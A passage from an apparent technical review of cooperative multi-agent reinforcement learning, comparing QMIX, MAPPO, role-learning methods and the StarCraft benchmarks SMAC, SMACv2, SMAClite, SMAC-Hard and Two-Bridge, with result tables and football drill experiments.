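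QMIX ranked A lowest for both agents. This ranking prevented it from giving (A, A) a higher value than (A, B) or (B, A), so it gave all five outcomes that include an A almost the same value. The average of their payoffs, one 8 and four −12s, is −8. Agent 1's highest value was for B and agent 2's was for C, so the team earned 0 instead of 8.

The monotonicity condition does not force this mistake. Estimates of 8 for (A, A) and −6 for everything else would also satisfy it, and both agents would then choose A. They even fit the payoffs better, with a total squared error of 288, compared with 320 for −8 in the five outcomes with an A and 0 in the rest. Training probably missed this solution because A looks bad to an agent whose partner is exploring at random. If the partner plays A with probability p and otherwise B or C, playing A is better only if

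8p − 12(1 − p) > −12p,

which means p must exceed 3/8. A random partner plays A only a third of the time. Once both agents start to favour B and C, p falls further.

The same thing can happen in a game that looks more like a battle. Son and colleagues had predators hunt prey on a grid, with a reward of 1 if at least two caught it together and a penalty if one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

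Son and colleagues' own method, QTRAN, learns an unrestricted estimate of the team's value alongside a sum of individual values. The two only have to agree on which joint action is best, and QTRAN found (A, A). *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) reports that another method, QPLEX, also reproduces the payoffs almost perfectly. But QTRAN did poorly when Samvelyan and colleagues tried it on three of the easiest SMAC maps. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that QTRAN has to approximate its constraints with penalties that are hard to optimise.

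Many SMAC tactics may also depend less on simultaneous choices than the matrix game does. For example, after one marine wounds an enemy, its teammates can see the enemy's lower health and attack it too.

### The original results

The table gives the percentage of battles won in Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments. For the learning methods, each figure is the best median across training runs near the end of training. The script, which ignores the limit on sight, has the whole team attack the closest enemy.

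| Agents against enemies | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers against 1 spine crawler | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots against the same | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against the same | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against the same | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
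| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| 20 zerglings, 4 banelings against the same | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
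| 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines against 1 medivac, 3 marauders, 8 marines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| Corridor: 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over the 14 maps, QMIX won 65 per cent of its games, VDN 53, independent Q-learning 31, the script 19 and COMA 17.5. Nearly all of QMIX's lead over VDN came from three maps: one with colossi, one with 27 marines and one with a medivac (a flying healer). Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX needed both the full state and a non-linear mixing network to do well consistently.

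No method made real progress on the corridor map, and Samvelyan and colleagues suspected this was because the agents rarely found the right tactic while exploring. They attributed COMA's poor results to the fact that it learns only from its latest battles, while the other three methods store old battles and learn from them repeatedly.

### Ordinary PPO catches up

OpenAI Five had learned Dota 2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but researchers working on small cooperative problems seldom used it because they believed it needed too much data. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested that belief in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. Their multi-agent version, MAPPO, keeps PPO's clipped objective and gives every agent the same policy network. Only the value network is centralised. It receives the full state during training, so it estimates V(s) instead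 of V(h). MAPPO does not calculate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, as COMA does, or divide the team's value among the agents, as VDN and QMIX do.

Yu and colleagues also tested IPPO, in which the value network sees only one agent's observations, and retuned QMIX with an equally large search over its settings. They trained each method until it stopped improving or reached 10 million steps. The table shows median win rates on the nine hardest maps, next to QMIX's results from 2019.

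| Map | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, tuned again | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 58 | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Zerglings and banelings | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 70 | 76 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 2 | 83 | 83 | 84 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 3 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
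| 27 marines against 30 | 49 | 39 | 70 | 94 |
| Medivac map | 69 | 88 | 87 | 91 |
| Corridor | 1 | 84 | 98 | 100 |

MAPPO matched or beat QMIX on every map here. But QMIX's win rate on the corridor map rose from 1 to 84 per cent without any change to its central idea, so much of the apparent progress since 2019 came from tuning and training. Training length alone could matter a great deal. On the medivac map, MAPPO had reached a win rate of only 52 per cent after as many steps as were used for RODE, a method that assigns roles to agents. With equal training, MAPPO did about as well as RODE or better on 10 of 14 maps.

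The results also weaken the earlier explanation that COMA failed because it discards its data. PPO discards its data after a few passes too, yet it learned to win on maps where COMA never won.

IPPO came close to MAPPO on every map except the one with 27 marines, so giving the value network the full state helped little in most battles. The difference was clearer in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO 20.8.

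Sharing networks among agents mattered much more. When Yu and colleagues gave each MAPPO agent its own networks, the win rate fell from 91 to 13 per cent on the medivac map and from 88 to 11 per cent with six hydralisks. As with OpenAI Five's heroes, a shared network learns from every unit's experience. IPPO's agents also shared their networks, so they were not fully independent, despite their name, and their success does not show that separately trained agents would learn to cooperate.

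### The details that made PPO work

Single-agent researchers often split each batch of PPO data into 32 or 64 parts and train on it tens of times, but on SMAC both practices hurt performance. MAPPO learned poor policies on the medivac and corridor maps with 15 passes over each batch, while 5 or 10 passes worked well. It solved none of the maps in the splitting test when each batch was split into four parts. Yu and colleagues suggest that smaller policy changes help because each agent's teammates then change less between updates. They also recommend a clipping limit ε below 0.2, the value OpenAI Five used. OpenAI had likewise found that Dota 2 data worked best when used about once.

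MAPPO's performance also depended on what information the value network received. Joining all the agents' observations made the input so large that learning suffered, especially with many agents. SMAC's own summary of the full state worked better, but it leaves out facts about individual agents, such as which actions are available to them. MAPPO did best when the value network received both the summary and the agent's own observations.

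On most maps, an agent is dead for about 20 per cent of the time steps. Its own features then become zero while the rest of the state stays the same, and the value network makes poor predictions from these unusual inputs. Yu and colleagues replaced the whole input with zeros and the agent's identity number, which clearly improved win rates compared with leaving the input alone or dropping those steps from training. Rescaling the value network's targets as rewards changed during training also helped on several maps and never hurt.

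### Later methods and a nearly solved benchmark

Later work has beaten most of these scores. MAPPO and a better-tuned version of QMIX both outperformed QMIX's 2019 results. *SMACv2* (2022) introduced a revised benchmark after finding that agents could win some SMAC battles while observing almost nothing. It still listed MAPPO and QMIX as state of the art.

*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that many algorithms now win nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. A high score there therefore no longer distinguishes methods. Panda and colleagues still chose MAPPO and QMIX as the multi-agent methods for testing their own StarCraft II benchmark, in which units must also decide whether to fight or head for a beacon.

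## What the StarCraft battle scenarios failed to test

By 2022 the best methods won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps, but a high win rate does not show that the agents had learned to react to what they saw. Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested this in *SMACv2* by removing the agents' observations.

### Winning without observations

The experiment compared two versions of agents trained with MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop version received the usual observations and the time step. The open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's own identity number, with no information about its allies' or enemies' positions or health. Both versions could use the full state during training. Open-loop QMIX trained only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

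| Battle | Best result of the open-loop agents |
|---|---|
| Zerglings and banelings; 2 stalkers, 3 zealots; 3 stalkers, 5 zealots; 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots (all against the same) | as good as with observations |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings; medivac map | good, but only QMIX learned the first |
| 8 marines against 9; 27 marines against 30 | high win rate, but well below agents with observations |
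| 5 marines against 6; 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots; 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 stalkers, 6 zealots; corridor | no good policy |

The open-loop agents did clearly worse overall and failed on four maps. On the other maps, agents could win many of their battles by repeating much the same sequence of actions each time.

This works because every battle on a SMAC map starts with the same units in the same places, and the enemy follows the same script. If nothing in a game is random, each state depends only on the previous state and the team's actions:

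sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

If a battle had no randomness, someone could record the actions of the best possible team and replay them with the same result every time. SMAC battles have some randomness, but on many maps too little to make the replay fail. Coordination also becomes easier, because every agent knows the time step and can learn what its teammates do at each step.

However, the open-loop agents still received the list of available actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only if that enemy is alive and within range. If a network always ranks "attack enemy 1" above "attack enemy 2", and both above "walk right", its agent walks right until an enemy comes into range, and shoots enemy 1 before enemy 2 whenever it can reach both. A team of such agents focuses its fire without any other information. Some of the open-loop agents' success may therefore have come from this list rather than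 from memorised timing.

Ellis and colleagues also measured how much QMIX's estimates of the team's value depended on the observations. They trained a new network to reproduce those estimates from 8,192 recorded battles while hiding some or all of the features. With everything hidden, the typical error was at most about 12 per cent of the average value on every map tested except the one with five marines against six. On the corridor map it was 7.8 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent when nothing was hidden.

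Predicting values accurately from the time step is weaker evidence that the agents could ignore what they saw. The open-loop agents failed in the corridor scenario even though the time step predicted its values well. A network can estimate how much reward remains from how long a battle has lasted, but that estimate does not determine which zergling a zealot should attack.

### Random teams, random positions and real ranges

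SMACv2 makes three changes to prevent agents from repeating fixed sequences. One is to draw each team's units at random from three types of one race, with the same probabilities in training and testing. When the armies are equal in size, both have the same mix of units. With five agents there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign the types, and with 20 agents there are about 3.5 billion.

Starting positions also vary. In some battles the agents start at random points on one side of the map, and the enemies start at the mirror image of those points. In others the agents start in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals.

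The third change replaces SMAC's uniform sight range of 9 and attack range of 6 with each unit's real values. In SMAC, a zealot could choose to attack an enemy from as far away as a stalker could, and would then walk up to it. SMACv2 sets a minimum attack range of 2, because attacking with close-combat units was otherwise too difficult.

Each race has five battle sizes: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Ellis and colleagues trained each method three times, for 10 million steps each time. The open-loop agents learned no good policy on any map, although they presumably still had the list of available actions. That list alone therefore cannot replace observations when the starting conditions vary.

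QMIX and MAPPO won about half of their battles against armies of equal size but very few against larger ones, especially when 20 units faced 23. The Zerg maps were the hardest for all methods. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, with a large lead on two Protoss maps, and it learned in fewer steps. Yu and colleagues had found that MAPPO matched or beat QMIX on the original maps.

This reversal may not be due to the new maps. Ellis and colleagues used a version of MAPPO without the changes to the value network's inputs that Yu and colleagues had found helpful. MAPPO was also still improving on several maps when training ended, so longer training might have changed the order again.

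### Testing whether hidden information matters

SMAC's limits on sight hide little that affects an agent's choices. An agent sees farther than it can shoot, so it sees every enemy it can attack, and the armies start close together. Hidden information makes teamwork harder only when one agent sees something that should change a teammate's action and the teammate cannot infer it.

Ellis and colleagues created a version of SMACv2 in which this happens often. The first agent to see an enemy can see it normally from then on. Each teammate has a probability p of being able to see it too. The game draws this once per teammate, and a teammate that fails the draw cannot see that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range.

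They also removed the list of available actions, because the choice of p made little difference when agents had it. An invalid attack now did nothing. Six agents fought five enemies because, in even battles, the agents struggled so much with more basic skills that the hidden information mattered little.

QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving the task in several cases with p = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with p = 0 and did little better with p = 0.5. QMIX's performance generally dropped less than MAPPO's.

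Hidden information clearly matters in this version, but the comparison does not show how much of the loss better teamwork could recover. Agents cannot send messages, so they can share what they see only through how they move and shoot. Ellis and colleagues describe p = 0 as the case in which only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. If the game enforces that, part of the loss comes from fewer agents being able to shoot each enemy, which communication could not fix.

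Panda and colleagues object that the hidden information here comes from random draws, whereas in the full game it comes from distance. A player in an ordinary match can see an enemy standing beside one of their units.

### An enemy with one order

Samvelyan and colleagues described SMAC's enemy as StarCraft II's built-in AI, playing at its "very difficult" level. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) doubted this in *SMAClite* because the enemy units behaved so simply. On three maps, the researchers kept the random seed fixed, changed the difficulty level and had the agents act at random. The enemy units behaved identically, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. The researchers then removed the AI player from the game, and the behaviour and rewards still did not change.

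Researchers have concluded that the built-in AI never gives orders to the enemy units in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). A script in each map file gives them a single order to move towards a point, usually where the agents start, and attack anything on the way. From then on they use the automatic targeting that every StarCraft unit has. SMAC's win rates therefore measure success against units following this one order, whatever the difficulty level.

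Agents can exploit an enemy that never learns. In Michalski and colleagues' own version of the game, two stalkers fought a spine crawler, a building that attacks nearby units. One stalker drew its attacks until nearly dead, then backed away, so the spine crawler turned to the other. This is a sensible tactic, but it depends on the enemy not learning to finish off a wounded target.

Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SMAC-Hard* that agents trained against one fixed opponent overfit to its weaknesses. Their benchmark lets researchers write scripts for the enemy, mix several scripts at random, or have a learning algorithm control each side. In its black-box test, agents face scripts they never met in training. They report that widely used algorithms struggled against edited and mixed opponents, and that learned policies transferred poorly to unfamiliar scripts.

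SMAC-Hard changes the opponent's behaviour, while SMACv2 changes the units and their positions, so doing well on one does not imply doing well on the other. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the opponent's effect by keeping the battle fixed and varying several features of the enemy's script. *SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-Hard with frozen teams of trained agents as opponents, some of which appear only in testing. It also uses the built-in AI at three difficulty levels, but these are effectively one opponent if the levels make no more difference than they did in SMAC.

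### Algorithms against each other

Another solution is to let the enemy learn. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) adapted two SMAC maps so that both teams could train at once. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale with eight algorithms, including QMIX, VDN, QTRAN, COMA and independent Q-learning.

| | Paired mode | Mixed mode |
|---|---|---|
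| Opponent | another algorithm, learning at the same time | one of nine frozen opponents, chosen at random for each battle |
| Maps | 7, all with equal armies | 10, three with unequal armies |
| Training | 10 million steps | 2 million steps |

The nine frozen opponents were the standard scripted enemy and one trained team from each algorithm. To make the paired battles fair, Li and colleagues gave both teams symmetrical positions and identical views. They also penalised both teams for a draw, so that neither would learn to avoid fighting.

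No algorithm was best on every map, but DOP was the strongest overall. Like COMA, it trains policies directly, but it can also learn from older battles. In the paired mode, DOP led on four of the seven maps for most of training, and QMIX led on two. In the mixed mode, DOP eventually won about 80 per cent of its battles.

The ranking of the algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tested in 2019 changed little. QMIX remained strong, with VDN close behind in the paired mode, and COMA again did worst. Li and colleagues did not include MAPPO, so their results do not show whether it is better than QMIX.

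Win rates in the paired mode fluctuated during training and stayed well below the near-perfect scores common on SMAC. Li and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to opponents that keep adapting. The average win rate across algorithms cannot exceed 50%, because one team's win is the other's loss. This prevents the scores from saturating, but it also means they would not rise if every algorithm improved equally.

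On the map with five marines against six, every algorithm controlling the five failed almost completely when COMA controlled the six. In a simple model where every surviving marine does equal damage, an army's strength grows with the square of its size, so the six should win with about √(6² − 5²) = 3.3 marines left. Yet QMIX had won 70 to 76 per cent of its battles with the five against SMAC's scripted enemy. COMA, the weakest of the learning algorithms, was evidently a much harder opponent than the script.

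Li and colleagues also tested whether varied opponents produce better agents. Agents trained in the paired and mixed modes usually beat agents trained only against the script, and the paired agents did slightly better than the mixed agents. But the paired agents had trained for five times as many steps, which could explain that difference. The mixed agents may also have benefited from training against teams similar to those they faced in the test.

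### Replacing the game engine

All these benchmarks except SMAClite and the 2026 test of varied scripts run the real StarCraft II, which is slow. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) introduced SMAX, which imitates SMAC's battles with simpler rules and without the game engine. SMAX can simulate thousands of battles at once on a graphics card. The table gives steps per second when agents act at random.

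| Battle | SMAC, 1 copy | SMAX, 1 copy | SMAX, 100 copies | SMAX, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots against the same | 83 | 540 | 45,000 | 2.7 million |
| 27 marines against 30 | 27 | 150 | 11,000 | 190,000 |

A single copy of SMAX runs only about six times as fast as SMAC, so most of the gain comes from running many copies at once. Rutherford and colleagues found that one complete training run was up to 31 times as fast. They also report a speed-up of 40,000 times on one graphics card, but this counts many training runs in parallel. That speed-up is more useful to a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment hundreds of times than to one waiting for a single result.

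Research in this field could improve if repeating experiments took less computation. Rutherford and colleagues cite a survey of 75 recent papers on multi-agent learning, half of which tested their methods in only one environment.

The disadvantage of SMAX is that it is a different game, and Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that its movement rules, combat rules and scripted enemy differ from SMAC's. They compared training results on the two and found some similarity. But on SMAX, the PPO methods did better than QMIX, and MAPPO clearly beat IPPO because its value network received the full state. On SMACv2, QMIX usually did better than MAPPO, and MAPPO and IPPO performed almost the same. The game may not be the only cause, since the implementations also differed, but a ranking of methods on SMAX may not hold in StarCraft.

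Michalski and colleagues tested this more directly with SMAClite, another imitation of SMAC. They trained agents in it and moved them to the real game without further training. The table shows average total rewards, on a scale designed to reach about 20.

| Battle | Start of training, in SMAC | After training, in SMAC | After training, in SMAClite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerglings and banelings | 18.97 | 19.84 | 19.14 |
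| 2 stalkers against 1 spine crawler | 0 | 11.4 | 16.22 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 3.13 | 9.33 | 18.1 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against the same | 3.09 | 8.96 | 20 |
| Medivac map | 1.87 | 6.70 | 24.63 |
| Corridor | 3.35 | 4.48 | 20.25 |

Training in SMAClite helped agents in StarCraft on all six maps, which Michalski and colleagues take as evidence that the two games require similar skills. On four of the maps, though, the agents lost about half their reward or more when they moved to StarCraft. On the corridor map they kept almost none of what they had learned. SMAClite's zerglings are worse at surrounding a line of zealots, so a formation that holds there can fail in StarCraft. On the SMAC map in the first row, agents at the very start of training already scored 18.97, so that map requires little learning.

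The medivac score is above 20 because the agents exploited SMAClite's reward for all damage, including damage to an enemy that has just recovered. They left the enemy's medivac alive until last so that it would heal its teammates, which the agents could then shoot again. SMAC subtracts reward when enemies heal, so this tactic does not increase the reward there.

### Fight or run for the beacon

Even with random positions and better opponents, these benchmarks test little except combat. Two-Bridge, which Panda and colleagues introduced in March 2026, adds a choice between two goals. A cliff divides its map into halves connected by two bridges. Five marines win if one reaches a beacon or they kill every enemy, and lose if they all die or five minutes pass.

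The benchmark has nine variants. The agents face three, five or eight enemy marines, and they start near the beacon, near the enemies or far from both. Exact starting positions vary between battles.

Two-Bridge avoids SMAC's fixed starts but keeps two of its other weaknesses. Panda and colleagues turned off fog of war, so nothing on the map is hidden from the agents. The enemies also stand still until provoked, and then they only shoot back.

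Panda and colleagues trained MAPPO, QMIX and MaskPPO, a single-agent method that controlled all five marines together. They trained each method three times on each variant, for 10 million steps per run, on a single workstation. Win rates rose clearly only on the variant with a close beacon, where MAPPO improved most. On the other six variants, they generally stayed below 60 per cent and fluctuated without a lasting rise. Some of that fluctuation is chance, because each test used only 32 battles per training run, so a three-run average near 50 per cent can easily move by 10 percentage points.

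Most failures came from running out of time. The agents rarely won by fighting, even when they had five marines against three. The rewards may have contributed, since reaching the beacon earned 25 and killing all the enemies earned only 10.

Panda and colleagues see the results as evidence that current methods struggle to choose a goal and commit to it. But beating three stationary marines with five should not require advanced tactics. The model used above for five marines against six predicts that four of the five attackers would survive. The hard part seems to be learning to cross the map and attack together, and more training or better settings might solve that.

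Both made a large difference when Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO and QMIX on SMAC. But their experiments were also limited to 10 million steps, and the curves on six Two-Bridge variants are flat, with no sign that a longer run would help. Testing a scripted team that walks to the enemy and attacks would show how hard the fights are. Much longer runs with several settings would then show whether the learning methods need new ideas or only more training.

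## Whether teammates learn different roles

In many SMAC battles, a team of marines can win when every marine follows the same rule, such as shooting the weakest enemy in range. Other tasks require teammates to behave differently from each other. In the simplest example, two agents each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice, and the team earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

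If both agents follow the same deterministic policy, they make the same choice and earn 0. If they share a policy that chooses A with probability α, the team's average reward is

2α(1 − α),

which is at most 0.5, when each agent flips a fair coin. Two separate policies can earn 1, because one can always choose A and the other always B. A single network can also earn 1 if it receives the agent's identity number as an extra input. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds this input to a shared network so that roles can develop, and OpenAI Five's network was told which hero it controlled.

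Larger teams can lose much more by sharing a policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game for an even number of agents, n. The game pays 1 only if the first half of the agents all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. Without identity numbers, the best shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ on average, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.125 for four and about 0.002 for ten.

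In most games, teammates see different things, so a shared policy can still give them different actions. This is harder when their situations are symmetrical. Fu and colleagues tested this in a grid game called Bridge, where two agents start on opposite sides of a narrow bridge and have to swap places, so one must wait. Separate policies and a shared policy given each agent's identity number both reached the best possible reward, −0.48. A shared policy without the numbers scored −0.64, and QMIX scored −1.18.

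### One network or several

Separate networks can represent anything that a shared network can, but they learn more slowly because each is trained on only one agent's experience. Fu and colleagues compared three versions of MAPPO on SMAC. The table shows the median percentage of battles won on some of the maps.

| Map | Shared network with identity numbers | Shared network without them | Separate networks |
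|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 89 | 35 | 44 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 97 | 87 | 78 |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 84 | 42 | 38 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88 | 80 | 11 |
| Corridor | 100 | 93 | 82 |
| Medivac map | 91 | 92 | 13 |

Sharing one network and giving each agent an identity number worked best in almost every test. Fu and colleagues suggest that separate networks do badly on maps with many agents because they have too many parameters to train. Team size cannot be the only cause, though, because separate networks won 78 per cent of battles with ten marines but only 11 per cent with six hydralisks.

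The benefit of identity numbers doesn't prove that the agents learned roles. SMAC's starting positions are fixed, so an agent's number also identifies where it started, which could help it repeat a memorised sequence of actions.

Another problem with separate networks is that two updates that would each raise the team's reward alone can lower it when made together. Suppose two agents each choose a number and the team earns the product. Their choices average −0.25 and 0.25, and one update can move each average by up to 1. The first agent raises its average to 0.75 because the second agent's is positive. At the same time, the second lowers its average to −0.75 because the first agent's is negative. The expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If the second agent instead updates after the first, it raises its average to 1.25, and the expected reward becomes 0.94.

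Kuba and colleagues update the agents one at a time, in random order, with each update taking the earlier ones into account. They proved that an idealised version of this procedure never makes the team worse. Their two practical methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, beat shared-network MAPPO on simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by separate agents. On the three SMAC maps they tried, every method won all its battles, and they concluded that sharing a policy is enough for SMAC.

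Whether shared or separate policies work better can also change during training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a language model in two roles, searching for information and writing answers. A shared policy did slightly better at first, but separate policies overtook it as the roles became more specialised.

### ROMA: inferring a role from the situation

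*Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) describes fully shared and fully separate policies as the ends of a spectrum. Researchers have tested several intermediate methods on SMAC.

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) represents an agent's role as three numbers, which can change at every step. One network takes the agent's observation and outputs a probability distribution, from which the agent samples its role. A second network converts the role into the weights of the agent's own value network, so agents with similar roles behave similarly. QMIX's mixing network then combines the agents' values.

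This design does not guarantee that the roles mean anything, so ROMA adds two terms to QMIX's usual training error, L_TD:

L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D.

The first new term, L_I, links an agent's role to its behaviour over time. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the role distribution based on the current observation and one that also uses the agent's past observations and actions. Minimising it discourages erratic role changes. The second term, L_D, encourages specialisation. For each pair of agents, it favours either similar roles or clearly different behaviour, and it penalises total difference so that each agent doesn't end up with a separate role.

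ROMA outperformed QMIX and the other methods tested, including a version of QMIX with about as many parameters as ROMA. In battles of 10 marines against 11, roles depended at first on position, which helped the marines form an arc around the enemy. Later, roles depended on health, and the healthiest marines moved forward to draw fire.

On the medivac map, the flying healer's role had separated from the others after 6 million training steps, and the team had started to win. The marines' and marauders' roles then separated too, and the win rate kept rising. A version of ROMA without the two extra terms never won on this map. Wang and colleagues conclude that specialised roles are necessary for the improvement.

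That conclusion may apply only to ROMA's design. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a shared network with no role mechanism or identity numbers won 92 per cent of battles on the same map. Its observations presumably showed whether it was controlling a marine or the medivac, which heals. The game's rules already give the medivac a different job, so this map is a weak test of whether learning can create roles.

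### RODE: limiting each role to some of the actions

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, define a role by the actions it allows. During the first 50,000 steps of training, a network learns to represent each action as a vector, from which it predicts the agent's next observation and the team's reward. It minimises

‖ô′ − o′‖² + 10(r̂ − r)²,

where ô′ and r̂ are the predictions. Actions with similar effects get similar vectors, and a clustering method divides them into groups. On the corridor map, it found three groups: attacking any zergling, moving towards the enemy and moving away.

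Each group of actions becomes a role. Every few steps, a shared network assigns each agent a role, and the agent can use only that role's actions until the next assignment. A zealot facing 24 zerglings has 30 actions, but needs to consider only a few of them while its role is to retreat.

After 2 million training steps, RODE had the highest win rate on 10 of SMAC's 14 maps, including all nine that are hard or very hard. It usually learned more slowly on the five easy maps. MAPPO later matched or beat RODE on most maps with the same amount of training.

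Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of RODE produced the improvement on the three hardest maps. When they kept the two levels of decisions but let every role use every action and removed the action vectors from the policies, RODE did about as well as QMIX. Giving each role a random subset of actions did not beat QMIX either. Most of the benefit therefore came from searching among a few actions with similar effects, rather than from simply giving agents different options.

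Roles defined this way can also transfer to larger teams. A policy trained with six zealots still won half its battles on new maps with three times as many agents, without further training of the policy.

### CDS: rewarding recognisable behaviour

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for behaving in ways that reveal which agent they are. Their method, CDS, aims to increase the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory, τ, the sequence of its observations and actions:

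I(τ; id) = E[ log( p(τ | id) / p(τ) ) ].

CDS estimates the mutual information between agents' identities and their behaviour, using their actions and what they observe next, and adds it to the team's reward. Suppose two footballers each either pass or shoot. If both pass half the time, an action gives no information about who took it, and the mutual information between player and action is 0. If one passes 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, it is 0.37. It reaches its maximum of log 2, or 0.69, when one always passes and the other always shoots.

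The method also divides each agent's value function into a shared part and an individual part:

Qᵢ = Q_shared + Qᵢ_individual.

A penalty on the size of each agent's individual part encourages agents to rely on the shared part unless they need to act differently. In a small test game where four agents had to collect dots from four rooms, they relied more on their individual parts to go to different rooms and more on the shared part to search for dots once inside.

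On the four hardest SMAC maps, CDS did better than QMIX, QPLEX and two methods that encourage exploration or individuality, but it did about the same as the others on two easier maps. On the corridor map, one zealot left the group and drew away most of the zerglings. It died, but its teammates had time to kill the few zerglings that remained, and then another zealot did the same.

### Football, where only one player has the ball

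Specialisation is easier to see in football, because players without the ball have to find other ways to be useful. *Google Research Football* (2019) introduced a three-dimensional football simulation for reinforcement learning, with shorter drills called the Football Academy. According to *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), a full match has 11 players on each side, lasts 3,000 frames and includes offside, fouls and fatigue. One agent can control the whole team, or a separate agent can control each player.

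Football differs from SMAC in ways that matter for learning roles. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) notes that football agents, unlike SMAC agents, do not get a list of available actions. SMAC also rewards every hit, whereas the agents in Li and colleagues' football experiments were rewarded only at the end, with 100 for a win and −1 otherwise. A team therefore has to pass and move into position many times before it receives any reward.

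In these experiments, players with shared parameters tended to behave alike and compete for the ball. With CDS, one player passed, another shot and a third made a run to threaten the defence. Each of the three scenarios started with an attack against players controlled by the game. CDS outperformed the same four methods in all three as it did on SMAC.

Fu and colleagues later compared CDS with two versions of MAPPO that had no diversity reward. In these tests the agents also received smaller rewards before scoring. The table shows the median percentage of attempts won. For CDS, it shows the better of two versions for each drill.

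| Drill | MAPPO, shared network with identity numbers | MAPPO, separate networks | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 91 | 90 | 84 |
| Counterattack, easy | 80 | 92 | 43 |
| Counterattack, hard | 68 | 68 | 35 |
| Corner | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Pass and shoot | 43 | 53 | 87 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 67 | 79 | 75 |

Separate networks did much better in the football drills than on the hardest SMAC maps. They clearly beat the shared network in three drills and roughly matched it in two. This suggests that specialised policies are more useful in football, although small teams may also have made separate networks easier to train.

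At least one version of MAPPO beat CDS, which rewards diversity, in every drill except "pass and shoot", so a diversity reward was usually unnecessary. Fu and colleagues think MAPPO got stuck in that drill because the extra distance-based rewards were misleading.

Most of this evidence comes from short drills. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) adds benchmarks for the full game. It also points out that earlier studies used different settings and measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

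### Measuring how different teammates are

To find out whether diversity helps, researchers need to measure it separately from winning. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare what two agents' policies would do with the same observation. Their measure, SND, is the average difference over all pairs of agents:

SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs i < j,

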